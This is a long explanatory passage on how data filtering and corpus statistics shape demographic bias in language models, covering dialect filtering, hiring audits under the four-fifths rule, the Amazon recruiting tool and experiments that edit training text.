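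### African American Language in newer corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same dialect model as Dodge and colleagues to look for African American Language in 12 open corpora. It made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents. In FineWeb-Edu, a separate baseline that keeps only educational text, the share was 0.0009%. For comparison, they cite an estimate that 80% of African Americans, or about 10% of all Americans, speak African American Language.

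Filters account for only part of this scarcity. By Deas and colleagues' counts, C4's word list removed 37% of the documents labeled as African American Language, close to the earlier estimate of 42%. But even without the list, such documents would have made up only 0.11% of the corpus instead of 0.07%. The highest share, 0.18%, was in RedPajama-v2, a huge collection of Common Crawl pages with relatively little filtering. Many speakers of African American Language write their websites in mainstream English, and much of the English-language web comes from outside the United States, so 10% was not a realistic share to expect in a web corpus.

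*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts more weight on filtering, citing the same low shares as evidence that quality and toxicity filters "disproportionately scrub" the dialect from corpora. Deas and colleagues' test of 16 automatic filters partly supports this. They took 235,490 RedPajama-v2 documents that the dialect model confidently labeled as African American Language and an equal number that it labeled as White-aligned. Thirteen of the filters, including language and toxicity filters, gave the African American Language documents lower average scores, which makes deletion more likely. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as an example of good text.

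This test has two problems. First, the dialect model is often wrong about web pages. Three native speakers of African American Language checked a sample of the texts it had picked out of C4. They found features of the variety in 44.7% of the texts the model had given a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those at 90% or more. Lists of search terms and names such as "Lil Wayne" seem to have misled it. The filter test used documents at 80% or more, so many of them may have been junk that a quality filter ought to remove. The same doubt applies to Dodge and colleagues' figure of 42%. Second, the White-aligned documents were about 50% longer, and other research has found that most quality filters give longer pages higher scores.

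In a further test, on text of known origin, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of conversations in African American Language higher than tweets or hip hop lyrics. So the filters would mostly keep the most natural examples, but crawlers would find few such transcripts online. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. If so, relaxing a filter would mainly add more lyrics and tweets, and developers who want ordinary speech would have to collect it separately.

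The text that remains is often a poor sample of the variety. Of the C4 texts in which the annotators recognized its features, they thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a person, and others were forum posts or advertisements in which companies imitated Black slang. The annotators also judged 28.9% of the C4 texts inappropriate for a language model to generate, compared with 48.1% without the word list, so the list did remove some of what it was supposed to. Many of the remaining inappropriate texts contained swear words that were misspelled or partly replaced with asterisks.

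These percentages are rough, because the annotators hardly agreed on what was inappropriate (kappa 0.188). On whether a text reinforced stereotypes, they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. All three were native speakers with training in linguistics, which suggests that a developer can't settle these questions by asking one well-qualified member of the community.

### Which websites score well

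Quality filters can also affect people whose language nobody would call offensive. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites and used them to identify each site's topic, location and, for individuals, occupation. They then ran ten filters, some for quality and some for English, on another page from each site. For most of the filters, they simulated deleting the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, so a filter that treated all groups alike would delete about 10% of each group's pages.

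A filter modeled on GPT-3's deleted 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors'. When set to keep only the top-scoring 10% of all pages, it kept 38% of news correspondents' pages. A filter trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 43% of game developers' pages. These patterns mostly follow from the text the filters were trained to treat as good, since pages linked from Reddit include a lot of news and software. But pages by people in less prestigious occupations also tended to score lower on all five model-based quality filters. The relationship was weak, and much of the deleted text may have been sales copy that language model developers can easily do without.

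The filters removed a smaller share of individuals' pages than of organizations'. One common set of rules on length, symbols and repetition deleted 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organizations'. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organizations can afford editors.

The language filters had a clearer geographic effect. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to delete pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe, although every page had already passed a first check for English. Part of the difference came from subject matter, because many of the Asian sites were product catalogs. But pages from Asia still had the lowest English scores after the researchers controlled for topic and length. Some pages included a translation beside the English text, and others contained names of people and places that the software did not recognize as English.

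Whether quality filters favor wealthy areas depends on which places are compared. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText tend to favor text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. This finding comes from a study of high school newspapers. Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's GDP and its pages' scores. Both results could be right, since differences between school districts may not show up in national averages. Lucy and colleagues did not examine race or gender, which people seldom state on such pages. They also point out that removal doesn't always harm writers, because some would rather not have their work in a training corpus.

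### Text about women and transgender people

The filters discussed so far mostly affect text written by members of a group. Stranisci and Hardmeier studied text about groups by calculating how often each of seven filters removed mentions of well-known people. They divided the people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial," a category that includes minorities such as African Americans.

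| Share of mentions removed | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Wikipedia-based quality filter | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
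| OpenWebText-based quality filter | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers systematically make women less visible. The effect is fairly consistent in direction but small. Every toxicity classifier removed less than 1% of the mentions of each group, and the gap for Perspective API is about five mentions of Western women per sample. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering, and applying C4's word list would lower that to 21.2%.

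The quality filters have a larger effect in the opposite direction. The OpenWebText-based filter would raise women's share of the mentions to 24.7%. Stranisci and Hardmeier set this result aside because quality filters don't reliably detect harmful text. That is reasonable if the question is about the side effects of removing it, but the quality filter affects the makeup of the finished corpus far more than the word list does.

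Part of the gap for women also comes from pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was "pornographic actor," which was not in the top five before filtering. For men, the occupations before and after were much the same. A developer may have good reason to remove pornography, as Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge. Removing it changes which women the corpus describes, though not necessarily for the worse.

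In their June 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues extended the comparison to transgender people. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% for cisgender (not transgender) people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. The researchers say they calculated these rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one of their four filters had flagged, which is why the rates are far higher than those in the table.

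A group can have a higher rate than another in a sample of flagged sentences but a lower rate in the whole corpus. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters flag 10 sentences about the first group, 8 of them because of the word list, and 100 about the second, 50 of them because of the word list. The list accounts for 80% of the flagged sentences about the first group and 50% of those about the second, but it would remove 0.8% of all sentences about the first group and 5% of all sentences about the second.

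The published rates also do not fit the description of the sample. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to 77.3%. The sample therefore seems to have included some sentences that no filter flagged, and it's unclear how many.

The audit supports a narrower claim about sexual vocabulary. The other three filters showed no similar gap for transgender people. The Hatebase list flagged 3.5% of the sentences about them and 5.7% of those about cisgender people, the Dolma classifier flagged 20.5% and 23.0%, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing in either group. C4's list probably matches some pornography that uses "transgender" as a category, along with some harmless text about transgender people, and the audit does not separate the two. C4's list also flagged 99.3% of the sentences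 mentioning Central Americans, but a rate that high may come from a batch of near-identical pages rather than from how people usually write about the region.

Some false alarms are obvious, such as when the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence explaining how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. The audit's two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged text in their sample, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of how often filters are wrong. The sample was weighted toward sentences on which filters and guardrails disagree. Such sentences are more likely to be borderline, so the sample probably contained too little of the obvious pornography that C4's list often matches. When Dodge and colleagues read whole documents that this list had deleted, they judged only 22% to 36% inoffensive or non-sexual, although their sample was also small and unusual. To learn how often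 a filter is actually wrong, a developer would need people to label a large random sample of the text it deletes.

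## Why is bias in hiring records harder to detect than hate speech?

A reader can usually tell what is wrong with a hateful post, but a single hiring record gives much less evidence of bias. "Applicant 212, accounting degree, six years' experience, not selected" may be accurate and polite, and the decision may have been fair. Unfairness appears only when someone compares many such records and finds that an employer turned down similar applicants from one group more often than from another. Filters that judge one document at a time cannot catch this unfairness, which is a form of distributional bias.

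To detect bias in hiring records, an auditor has to know who applied, whom the employer hired, which group each applicant belongs to and, ideally, how qualified each one was. A hate speech filter doesn't need this information.

### The four-fifths rule

Suppose an employer has 500 qualified applicants, 300 men and 200 women, and hires 40% of the men (120) and 25% of the women (50). All 500 records are accurate and none contains an insult, but the women's selection rate is only 62.5% of the men's (0.25/0.40).

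Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars US employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers unintended but unjustified disparities as well as deliberate discrimination, according to Brookings, a research institute. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by US regulators, a group suffers adverse impact if its selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The invented employer's ratio of 0.625 is below that threshold, and it would have had to hire 64 women instead of 50 to reach it.

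The gap must also be too large to put down to chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use the standard test, which divides the difference between the two selection rates by its standard error and requires a result of at least 1.96:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. For the invented employer, *p* is 170/500 = 0.34 and *z* is about 3.5. An employer a tenth of the size that hired 12 of 30 men and 5 of 20 women would have the same ratio of 0.625, but its *z* would be only about 1.1. Even with complete records, an auditor could not tell whether that employer's gap came from bias or chance.

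Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal. A 2025 executive order also put this approach to discrimination under scrutiny, and its effect on future policy was still unclear when Bommasani and colleagues published their paper in 2026.

### Deleting the gender column

Deleting applicants' gender from an employer's past decisions before training a model on them often fails to prevent bias, because the records still contain proxies, which are features that reveal a person's group when it is not stated.

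Suppose 100 of the 200 women in the example attended a women's college and none of the men did. The college made no difference to the old decisions, so the employer hired 25% of the women who went there and 25% of the other women. Without the gender column, the model can only compare applicants who list the college with applicants who don't.

| What the model can see | Applicants | Hired | Rate |
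|---|---|---|---|
| Women's college | 100 women | 25 | 25% |
| No women's college | 300 men and 100 women | 145 | 36.25% |

The model learns that the college lowers applicants' chances, although nobody held it against them. If the employer interviews only applicants with a predicted chance of being hired above 30%, all 300 men get an interview but only 100 of the 200 women do. The impact ratio is then 0.5, worse than the 0.625 in the original records.

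The cutoff causes much of this disparity. If the employer instead chose applicants by lottery, with each person's chance proportional to the model's score, the ratio would be about 0.84 and would pass the four-fifths rule. The same model can therefore widen or narrow the old gap, depending on how the employer uses its scores.

Few features identify gender as clearly as attendance at a women's college, but many weaker ones together can have a similar effect. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 short biographies from Common Crawl and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text after the job title. They then deleted first names, pronouns, and titles such as "Mr." and "Ms." and retrained the classifiers. A separate classifier could still identify the person's gender from the remaining text 68% of the time, compared with 50%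 for random guessing. The most revealing words included "women," "husband" and "mother," but so many others were correlated with gender that deleting them all was not feasible.

Removing names and pronouns shrank the gaps between men and women and left the classifiers about as accurate as before. But the classifiers still tended to recognize women less reliably than men in mostly male occupations, and men less reliably than women in mostly female ones. The correlation between an occupation's share of women and the classifier's advantage for women fell from between 0.82 and 0.86 to between 0.71 and 0.74.

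Such gaps can make an imbalance worse. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. Before the deletions, the simplest classifier recognized 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. The share of women among the surgeons it recognized was therefore

(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) ≈ 11.6%.

A recruiter who used this classifier to search the web for surgeons would start with a list that had a higher share of men than the surgeons' biographies do. But guessing someone's occupation is much simpler than deciding whom to hire, and some of the remaining differences may be legitimate because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, men and women in the same occupation may have different specialties.

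### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case of a proxy in hiring software comes from Amazon. Dastin (2018) described the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on interviews with five people familiar with it who spoke anonymously. Amazon began building the software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Its engineers created 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

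By 2015 Amazon had realized that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software gave lower ratings to résumés that contained the word "women's," as in "women's chess club captain," and to graduates of two women's colleges. It gave higher ratings to people who described their work with verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured." Amazon edited the programs to treat the terms it had found as neutral, but the models could still pick up other proxies for gender. By early 2017 the company had disbanded the team.

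This case is poor evidence about pretraining corpora because Amazon trained the tool on résumés sent to the company over ten years, not on web text. The team also hoped to build software that would crawl the web, but its purpose was to find people worth recruiting.

It is also unclear exactly how the tool came to penalize women. Dastin attributes the bias to the fact that most of the résumés came from men, but his report doesn't establish whether the models learned to predict Amazon's past decisions or to rate applicants by their resemblance to earlier ones. If they rated resemblance, the shortage of women could explain the penalty. If they predicted decisions, the shortage would not be enough, because the word "women's" would predict rejection only if the company had rejected women more often than comparable men. An employer could correct bias learned from past decisions by changing its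 decisions, but correcting bias learned from resemblance would require a different training method or a different set of résumés.

Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random by the time Amazon gave up on it. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

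### What pooled audits miss

An auditor who has every record, including each applicant's race, can still miss adverse impact by grouping the records in the wrong way. Bommasani and colleagues found this in data from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for employers. The data covers about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

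Applicants to these positions play online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model recommends applicants it scores above 0.5. The researchers treat everyone else as rejected, because the average position received 2,404 applications and a hiring manager was unlikely to look at people the model had not recommended.

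Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the vendor comfortably passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled their data in the same way and also found no adverse impact.

But federal guidelines apply the rule to each job. When Bommasani and colleagues tested the positions separately, 10.62% had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.32% had adverse impact against Asian applicants. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have advanced.

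Two invented positions show how pooling can hide such a problem.

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate / White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 80 of 200 (40%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | 0.60 |
| Warehouse worker | 120 of 200 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 200 of 400 (50%) | 204 of 400 (51%) | 1.02 |

Hiring for the analyst position fails the four-fifths rule badly, by a statistically significant gap (*z* is about 2.7). Hiring for the warehouse position treats both groups alike. Yet in the pooled figures, Black applicants appear to do slightly better, because most of them applied for the job that was easier to get.

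Pooling can also hide bias when a vendor favors a group for some jobs and disfavors it for others. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study for general readers, uses an example of this kind. It probably explains little of the actual result, since only 0.5% of the positions tested had adverse impact against White applicants. Differences in where people applied are a likelier explanation, along with simple dilution, because around nine in ten positions passed the test. (The summary also says that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact against them. According to the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 30.7%.)

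The percentages of positions are less certain than they look. They cover only positions for which at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 positions in the analysis for Black applicants and 883 for Asian applicants. About 60% of all applicants had not reported their race, and the researchers expect that the missing data led them to underestimate the total amount of adverse impact. Testing hundreds of positions also produces some failures by chance, so they applied a statistical correction that limits false discoveries. The correction lowered the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%.

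The study covers one vendor's game-based assessments, which involve neither a language model nor web text, so it offers no direct evidence about pretraining corpora. It also has no independent measure of the applicants' suitability, so it can't show that equally qualified people received different treatment, as they do in the invented example of the 500 applicants. But it is strong evidence that bias can be hard to find even in well-organized records. The games did not explicitly include demographic information, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built. Researchers funded by pymetrics confirmed that it had done so for the seven models they inspected.

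Some patterns are visible only to someone who can follow the same applicant from one employer to the next, so an employer would miss them even if it audited each of its positions. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them. Bommasani and colleagues compared such rates of complete rejection with those they would expect if each position's decisions were independent, and the actual rates were higher for every number of applications. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and the rate of complete rejection was about what independent decisions would produce.

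Official audits may repeat the pooling mistake. New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated hiring tools, and the city's guidance describes bias audits that use a vendor's data from several employers. The guidance's example calculation appears to merge all of the data, so a vendor like the one in the table could pass such an audit.

### Hiring-related text on the web

Amazon and pymetrics both had databases of applicants, but language model developers have no such database for the hiring-related text in a pretraining corpus. Even the amount of that text is uncertain. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to sort a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl into 24 topics and 24 formats. "Education & Jobs" made up 5.5% of the corpus, or roughly 11 billion tokens. That topic also includes teaching, academia and professional certification,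 while pages about human resources belong to "Finance & Business." Résumés, job advertisements and career advice have no separate categories, so the share of each is unknown.

Filtering also changes how much of this text a model is trained on. When Wettig and colleagues selected pages with the educational filter from FineWeb-Edu, the share of pages about "Education & Jobs" rose to 8.7%. The share of personal "about" pages, where people often describe their careers, fell from 1.1% to 0.2%. The filter presumably favored lessons and course material over biographies, so the larger "Education & Jobs" share may not mean more text about hiring.

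Job advertisements can be openly discriminatory. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) studied 332,044 English-language advertisements from an Indian government job portal and found that about 2% stated a preference for men or women. A single hiring document usually doesn't reveal bias, but a reader can recognize the discrimination in any one of these advertisements. However, a line such as "female receptionist required" is polite and contains nothing that a filter for hate speech or obscenity is designed to remove. Nobody has shown that these advertisements are in a pretraining corpus, and the 2% figure may not hold in countries where the law forbids such preferences.

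People also post their résumés online. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes an audit of 12.8 million samples from CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. Some of the images contained résumés. Because CommonPool is not a text corpus, the audit can't show how many résumés are in a language model's training text.

Biographies are easier to count, but they are an unrepresentative sample of working people. De-Arteaga and colleagues collected biographies from 28 occupations, and 118,400 of them, or 30%, were of professors. Professors make up far less than 30% of the workforce, but universities tend to publish a page for each of them.

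None of these studies counts records of hiring decisions in a text corpus. There may be few to find, since employers seldom publish the names of people they rejected, and résumés and biographies mostly list the jobs people got. Nobody can calculate a selection rate without knowing who applied. The invented employer that hired 120 men and 50 women would have a staff page showing that 29% of its new employees were women. Another employer could receive applications from 300 men and 125 women, hire 40% of each group, and publish an identical page. The first employer fails the four-fifths rule and the second passes it, but a model trained on the two pages would be trained on the same text.

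There is better evidence that web corpora contain skewed descriptions of who does which job than that they contain records of whom employers accepted and rejected. The phrase "biased hiring data" is therefore misleading if it means such records. Some of the skew is false, but some is accurate, as when most biographies of surgeons are about men because most surgeons are men.

### Age and gender online

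Researchers can identify false skew in online material by comparing it with an outside benchmark. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) did this for age in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*. US census data show no systematic age differences between men and women in the workforce, yet in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women appeared younger than men across occupations and social roles. In sales, for instance, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but Google's images showed men as older. The gap was larger for occupations with higher status and pay, though those correlations were weak (about 0.1).

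The evidence for text is less direct, because Guilbeault and colleagues measured the associations that nine language models had learned rather than counting ages in a corpus. They started with GPT-2 Large, an early open model from OpenAI, and placed 3,495 occupations and social roles on one scale from female to male and another from young to old. The two scales were strongly correlated (0.87), so roles the model associated with men were usually also associated with older age. The other eight models showed similar patterns. GPT-2 Large is a base model, so its training text is the most likely source of the association, but the result can't show how often that text misstates anyone's age.

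The researchers also had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The women in the résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100, older applicants received higher scores, and each year of age added about 0.04 points more for men than for women, or only 1.2 points over 30 years. Among young applicants, ChatGPT scored women higher than men. Because GPT-4o mini has also gone through post-training, its résumés are weaker evidence about web text than GPT-2's associations.

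## How does a pattern in the corpus become a pattern in generated text?

A language model learns skewed associations the same way it learns grammar. During pretraining, it predicts each next token (usually a word or part of a word) throughout the corpus. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make that token slightly more probable.

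### Why the model matches the corpus

Suppose a corpus contains the opening "The nurse said that" 100 times, followed by "she" 80 times and "he" 20 times. Let *q* be the probability the model gives to "she," and 1 − *q* the probability it gives to "he." Each "she" in the corpus pushes the model's score for that word up in proportion to 1 − *q*, the amount by which the prediction fell short. Each "he" pushes the score down in proportion to *q*. The pushes balance when

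80(1 − *q*) = 20*q*,

which gives *q* = 0.8, the frequency in the corpus.

The same answer follows from the loss, the penalty that training minimizes. For this opening, the average loss is −[0.8 ln *q* + 0.2 ln(1 − *q*)]. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives the two pronouns equal probability, 0.50 if it matches the corpus, and 0.64 if it increases the skew to 95%. Training therefore moves the model toward the corpus's 80%, whether it starts above or below that figure. The calculation is the same whether most nurses are women or writers leave out the men.

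Most word sequences longer than a few words occur only once in a corpus, so a model can't rely on counts of which word followed each one. It uses the same weights for every prediction, so adjusting them for one sentence about a nurse also changes its predictions for other sentences about nurses, including sentences nobody has written yet. Training on many staff pages where the engineers are men can therefore make "he" more likely in a new story about an engineer, even though none of the pages contains the general claim that engineers are men.

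### Measuring an association

Researchers who want to compare a model with its corpus need a number for how strongly two words go together in the corpus. Raw counts are a poor choice because common words occur near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [*P*(*u*, *v*) / (*P*(*u*) *P*(*v*))]

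In a hypothetical corpus of a million short passages, 2,000 contain "nurse," 150,000 contain "she" and 300,000 contain "he." If the words were unrelated, 15% of the "nurse" passages would contain "she" and 30% would contain "he."

| | Passages with "nurse" | Expected by chance | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "she" | 900 | 300 | 3.00 | 1.58 |
| "he" | 400 | 600 | 0.67 | −0.58 |

"Nurse" occurs with "she" three times as often as chance would predict, and with "he" two-thirds as often as chance would predict. The difference between the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two pairs, 2.17, measures how much more strongly the corpus associates nurses with women than with men.

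Next-word training works on raw frequencies, so PMI does not directly predict what a model will write. Suppose "lawyer" also appears in 2,000 passages, 700 of them with "he" and 500 with "she." The PMI is higher for "she" (0.74) than for "he" (0.22) because "she" is rarer in this corpus, but a model trained on the corpus would still tend to write about male lawyers. A corpus that mentions men more often than women can make men the default in most occupations, even some where "she" has the higher PMI.

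### When stereotypes appear during training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed this process in more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Most came from Olmo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, and Pythia, a family of open models built for research.

They used two sets of paired sentences. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. StereoSet has 2,106 pairs that usually keep the group and change the description, so that Italians are "lazy" in one sentence and "diligent" in the other. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length. A score of 50% is supposed to mean no preference.

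In the smallest Olmo 2 model, which has about a billion weights, the scores rose most sharply within the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pretraining. In an additional run with more frequent checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score was 46.1% before any training, 54.0% after 5,000 steps and 57.7% after 20,000. The model's score after all later training, including post-training, was 59.7%. Pythia's billion-weight model made about three-quarters of its total gain in the first 8% of pretraining.

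The first 130,000 steps of Olmo 2 are early only relative to the rest of its training. They cover about 273 billion tokens, nearly as many as the 300 billion that each Pythia model processes in its entire training.

The untrained model's scores also show that 50% is an unreliable dividing line. On pairs about religion, that model preferred the stereotyped sentence only 20.7% of the time, before it could have learned anything about religion. Its preferences presumably reflect how the words divide into tokens. The finished model scored about 44% on religion, more than double the untrained model's score, though 44% alone would suggest a mild preference against stereotypes. Changes during training are therefore easier to interpret than a single score.

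Yahia and colleagues propose that models learn stereotypes as part of learning which words go together. To test this, they calculated pointwise mutual information (PMI) from samples of the two models' training text, counting words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. For each pair of sentences, they subtracted the PMI of the anti-stereotyped wording from that of the stereotyped wording. They compared these differences with the models' preferences, after adjusting for sentence length and word frequency.

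An untrained model showed no relationship between the strength of a stereotype in the corpus and its strength in the model. From step 2,000 of training onward, pairs with a stronger stereotype in the corpus tended to produce a stronger one in the model, on both tests and in both model families. The relationship held for most kinds of bias and remained fairly stable to the end of training.

This fits what we would expect from the loss, but it does not prove that word associations cause the preferences. Text that often puts "Italy" near "lazy" probably also contains jokes, arguments and stories that express the same stereotype in other words, and the model may learn from those. The timing is even weaker evidence. Bias scores rose together with scores on a test of general language ability (the correlation was 0.90 for CrowS-Pairs), but any two things a model learns early will show a high correlation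 across checkpoints.

### Different random seeds and different corpora

Chance also affects training, because a random seed determines the model's initial weights and the order of its training text. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models of 410 million weights that differed only in their seeds. Final CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4 points, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the gap is 14 pairs.

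They also compared 25 models, each with one billion weights, that differed in their training data. Scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet. The training data seems to affect the scores, but all 25 models were biased toward stereotypes on both tests.

It is much harder to say which data is better. Removing Reddit posts from one corpus brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Mixing corpora gave no simple pattern either. Models trained on two separate corpora scored 61.0% and 61.9% on StereoSet, while a model trained on a mixture of one-quarter the first corpus and three-quarters the second scored 63.5%.

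Quality filtering was just as uneven. The researchers looked at models trained on only the 10% of documents in a corpus that a quality filter ranked highest.

| Corpus and filter | CrowS-Pairs before | CrowS-Pairs after | Change | Change on StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by quality | 56.05% | 59.75% | +3.70 | +2.00 |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by quality | 59.15% | 57.30% | −1.85 | +1.00 |
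| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by educational value | 59.15% | 52.00% | −7.15 | −1.95 |

Differences this small could partly be due to chance, because the comparison uses only one seed for each corpus. If seeds cause as much variation here as in the ten Pythia models, the difference between two otherwise identical models would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points (1.2 × √2). The drop of 1.85 would then be unremarkable, and the rise of 3.70 would be suggestive but not conclusive, given how many corpora the researchers compared. These figures don't establish that quality filtering helps one corpus and harms another, but they do show that nobody can assume it reduces stereotypes.

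The drop of 7.15 points is too large to dismiss in the same way. It came from applying the educational classifier behind FineWeb-Edu very strictly. But a model trained on FineWeb-Edu itself scored 57.2%, almost exactly the average for the 25 corpora, so selecting educational text doesn't reliably lower the score.

### Experiments that change the training text

The best way to separate cause from correlation is to change the text and train the model again. In an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated the last part of training for several of their models on edited text. They changed most masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the last 7% of the training text, and in another version in the last 21%. They kept everything else the same, including document order.

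The edits reduced gender bias on WinoBias, which tests whether a model matches pronouns to occupations by stereotype. The model with 6.9 billion weights went from favoring stereotyped answers to favoring anti-stereotyped ones. This is direct evidence that the frequency of gendered words in the corpus affects a model's stereotypes.

It is less clear that the edits weakened the association between particular jobs and particular genders. Changing "he" to "she" throughout a corpus makes "she" more likely after every occupation, including nursing. On a test with equal numbers of mostly male and mostly female jobs, a model that always chose "she" would give the stereotyped answer half the time, the same score as a model with no gender stereotypes.

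The experiment also qualifies the finding that models learn stereotypes early. If the preferences had become fixed in the first 7% of training, editing the text used in the last 7% should have had little effect. A more likely explanation for the plateau is that later text usually contains the same associations as earlier text, so the upward and downward pushes stay balanced until the text changes. Stereotypes may form early but still be changeable late in pretraining.

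In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of experiment into a general method. A researcher chooses test questions on which a model shows the behavior of interest, then finds the documents that seem relevant to those questions in one stretch of the training text. The researcher edits these documents, returns to the checkpoint just before that stretch, and repeats the training. Any difference between the original model and the retrained one is an effect of the edits.

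In their study of gender bias, Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the gender of pronouns only in documents that mentioned the occupations being tested. This matches the theory more closely than changing pronouns everywhere. The swaps reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, so the pairing of pronouns with occupations is one of its causes. Some of the remaining bias may come from text the model had processed before the edited stretch, and some from documents that convey a stereotype without pairing a pronoun with a job title.

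An older experiment shows a similar effect for political opinions. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two existing models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning or right-leaning news and Reddit posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally moved toward the slant of the added text, though most shifts were small.

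Feng and colleagues then trained some of the models to detect hate speech. Those trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate against groups such as Black and LGBTQ+ people, while those trained on right-leaning text were better at detecting hate against white people and men. Developers often build toxicity classifiers from pretrained models, so a slant in one corpus can affect what a filter removes from the next corpus.

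### Do models amplify the bias in their corpus?

The training loss gives no reason to expect a language model to amplify the biases in its data, since it penalizes overstating a pattern as well as understating it. A model could still amplify them because it has learned the frequencies imperfectly, or because of how a program chooses words from the model's probabilities.

The choice of words can have a large effect. If the program picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, a nurse whom the model expects to be "she" with 80% probability will be "she" in about 80% of stories. But developers often lower a setting called temperature, which favors likely words. A temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.7, the 80% becomes

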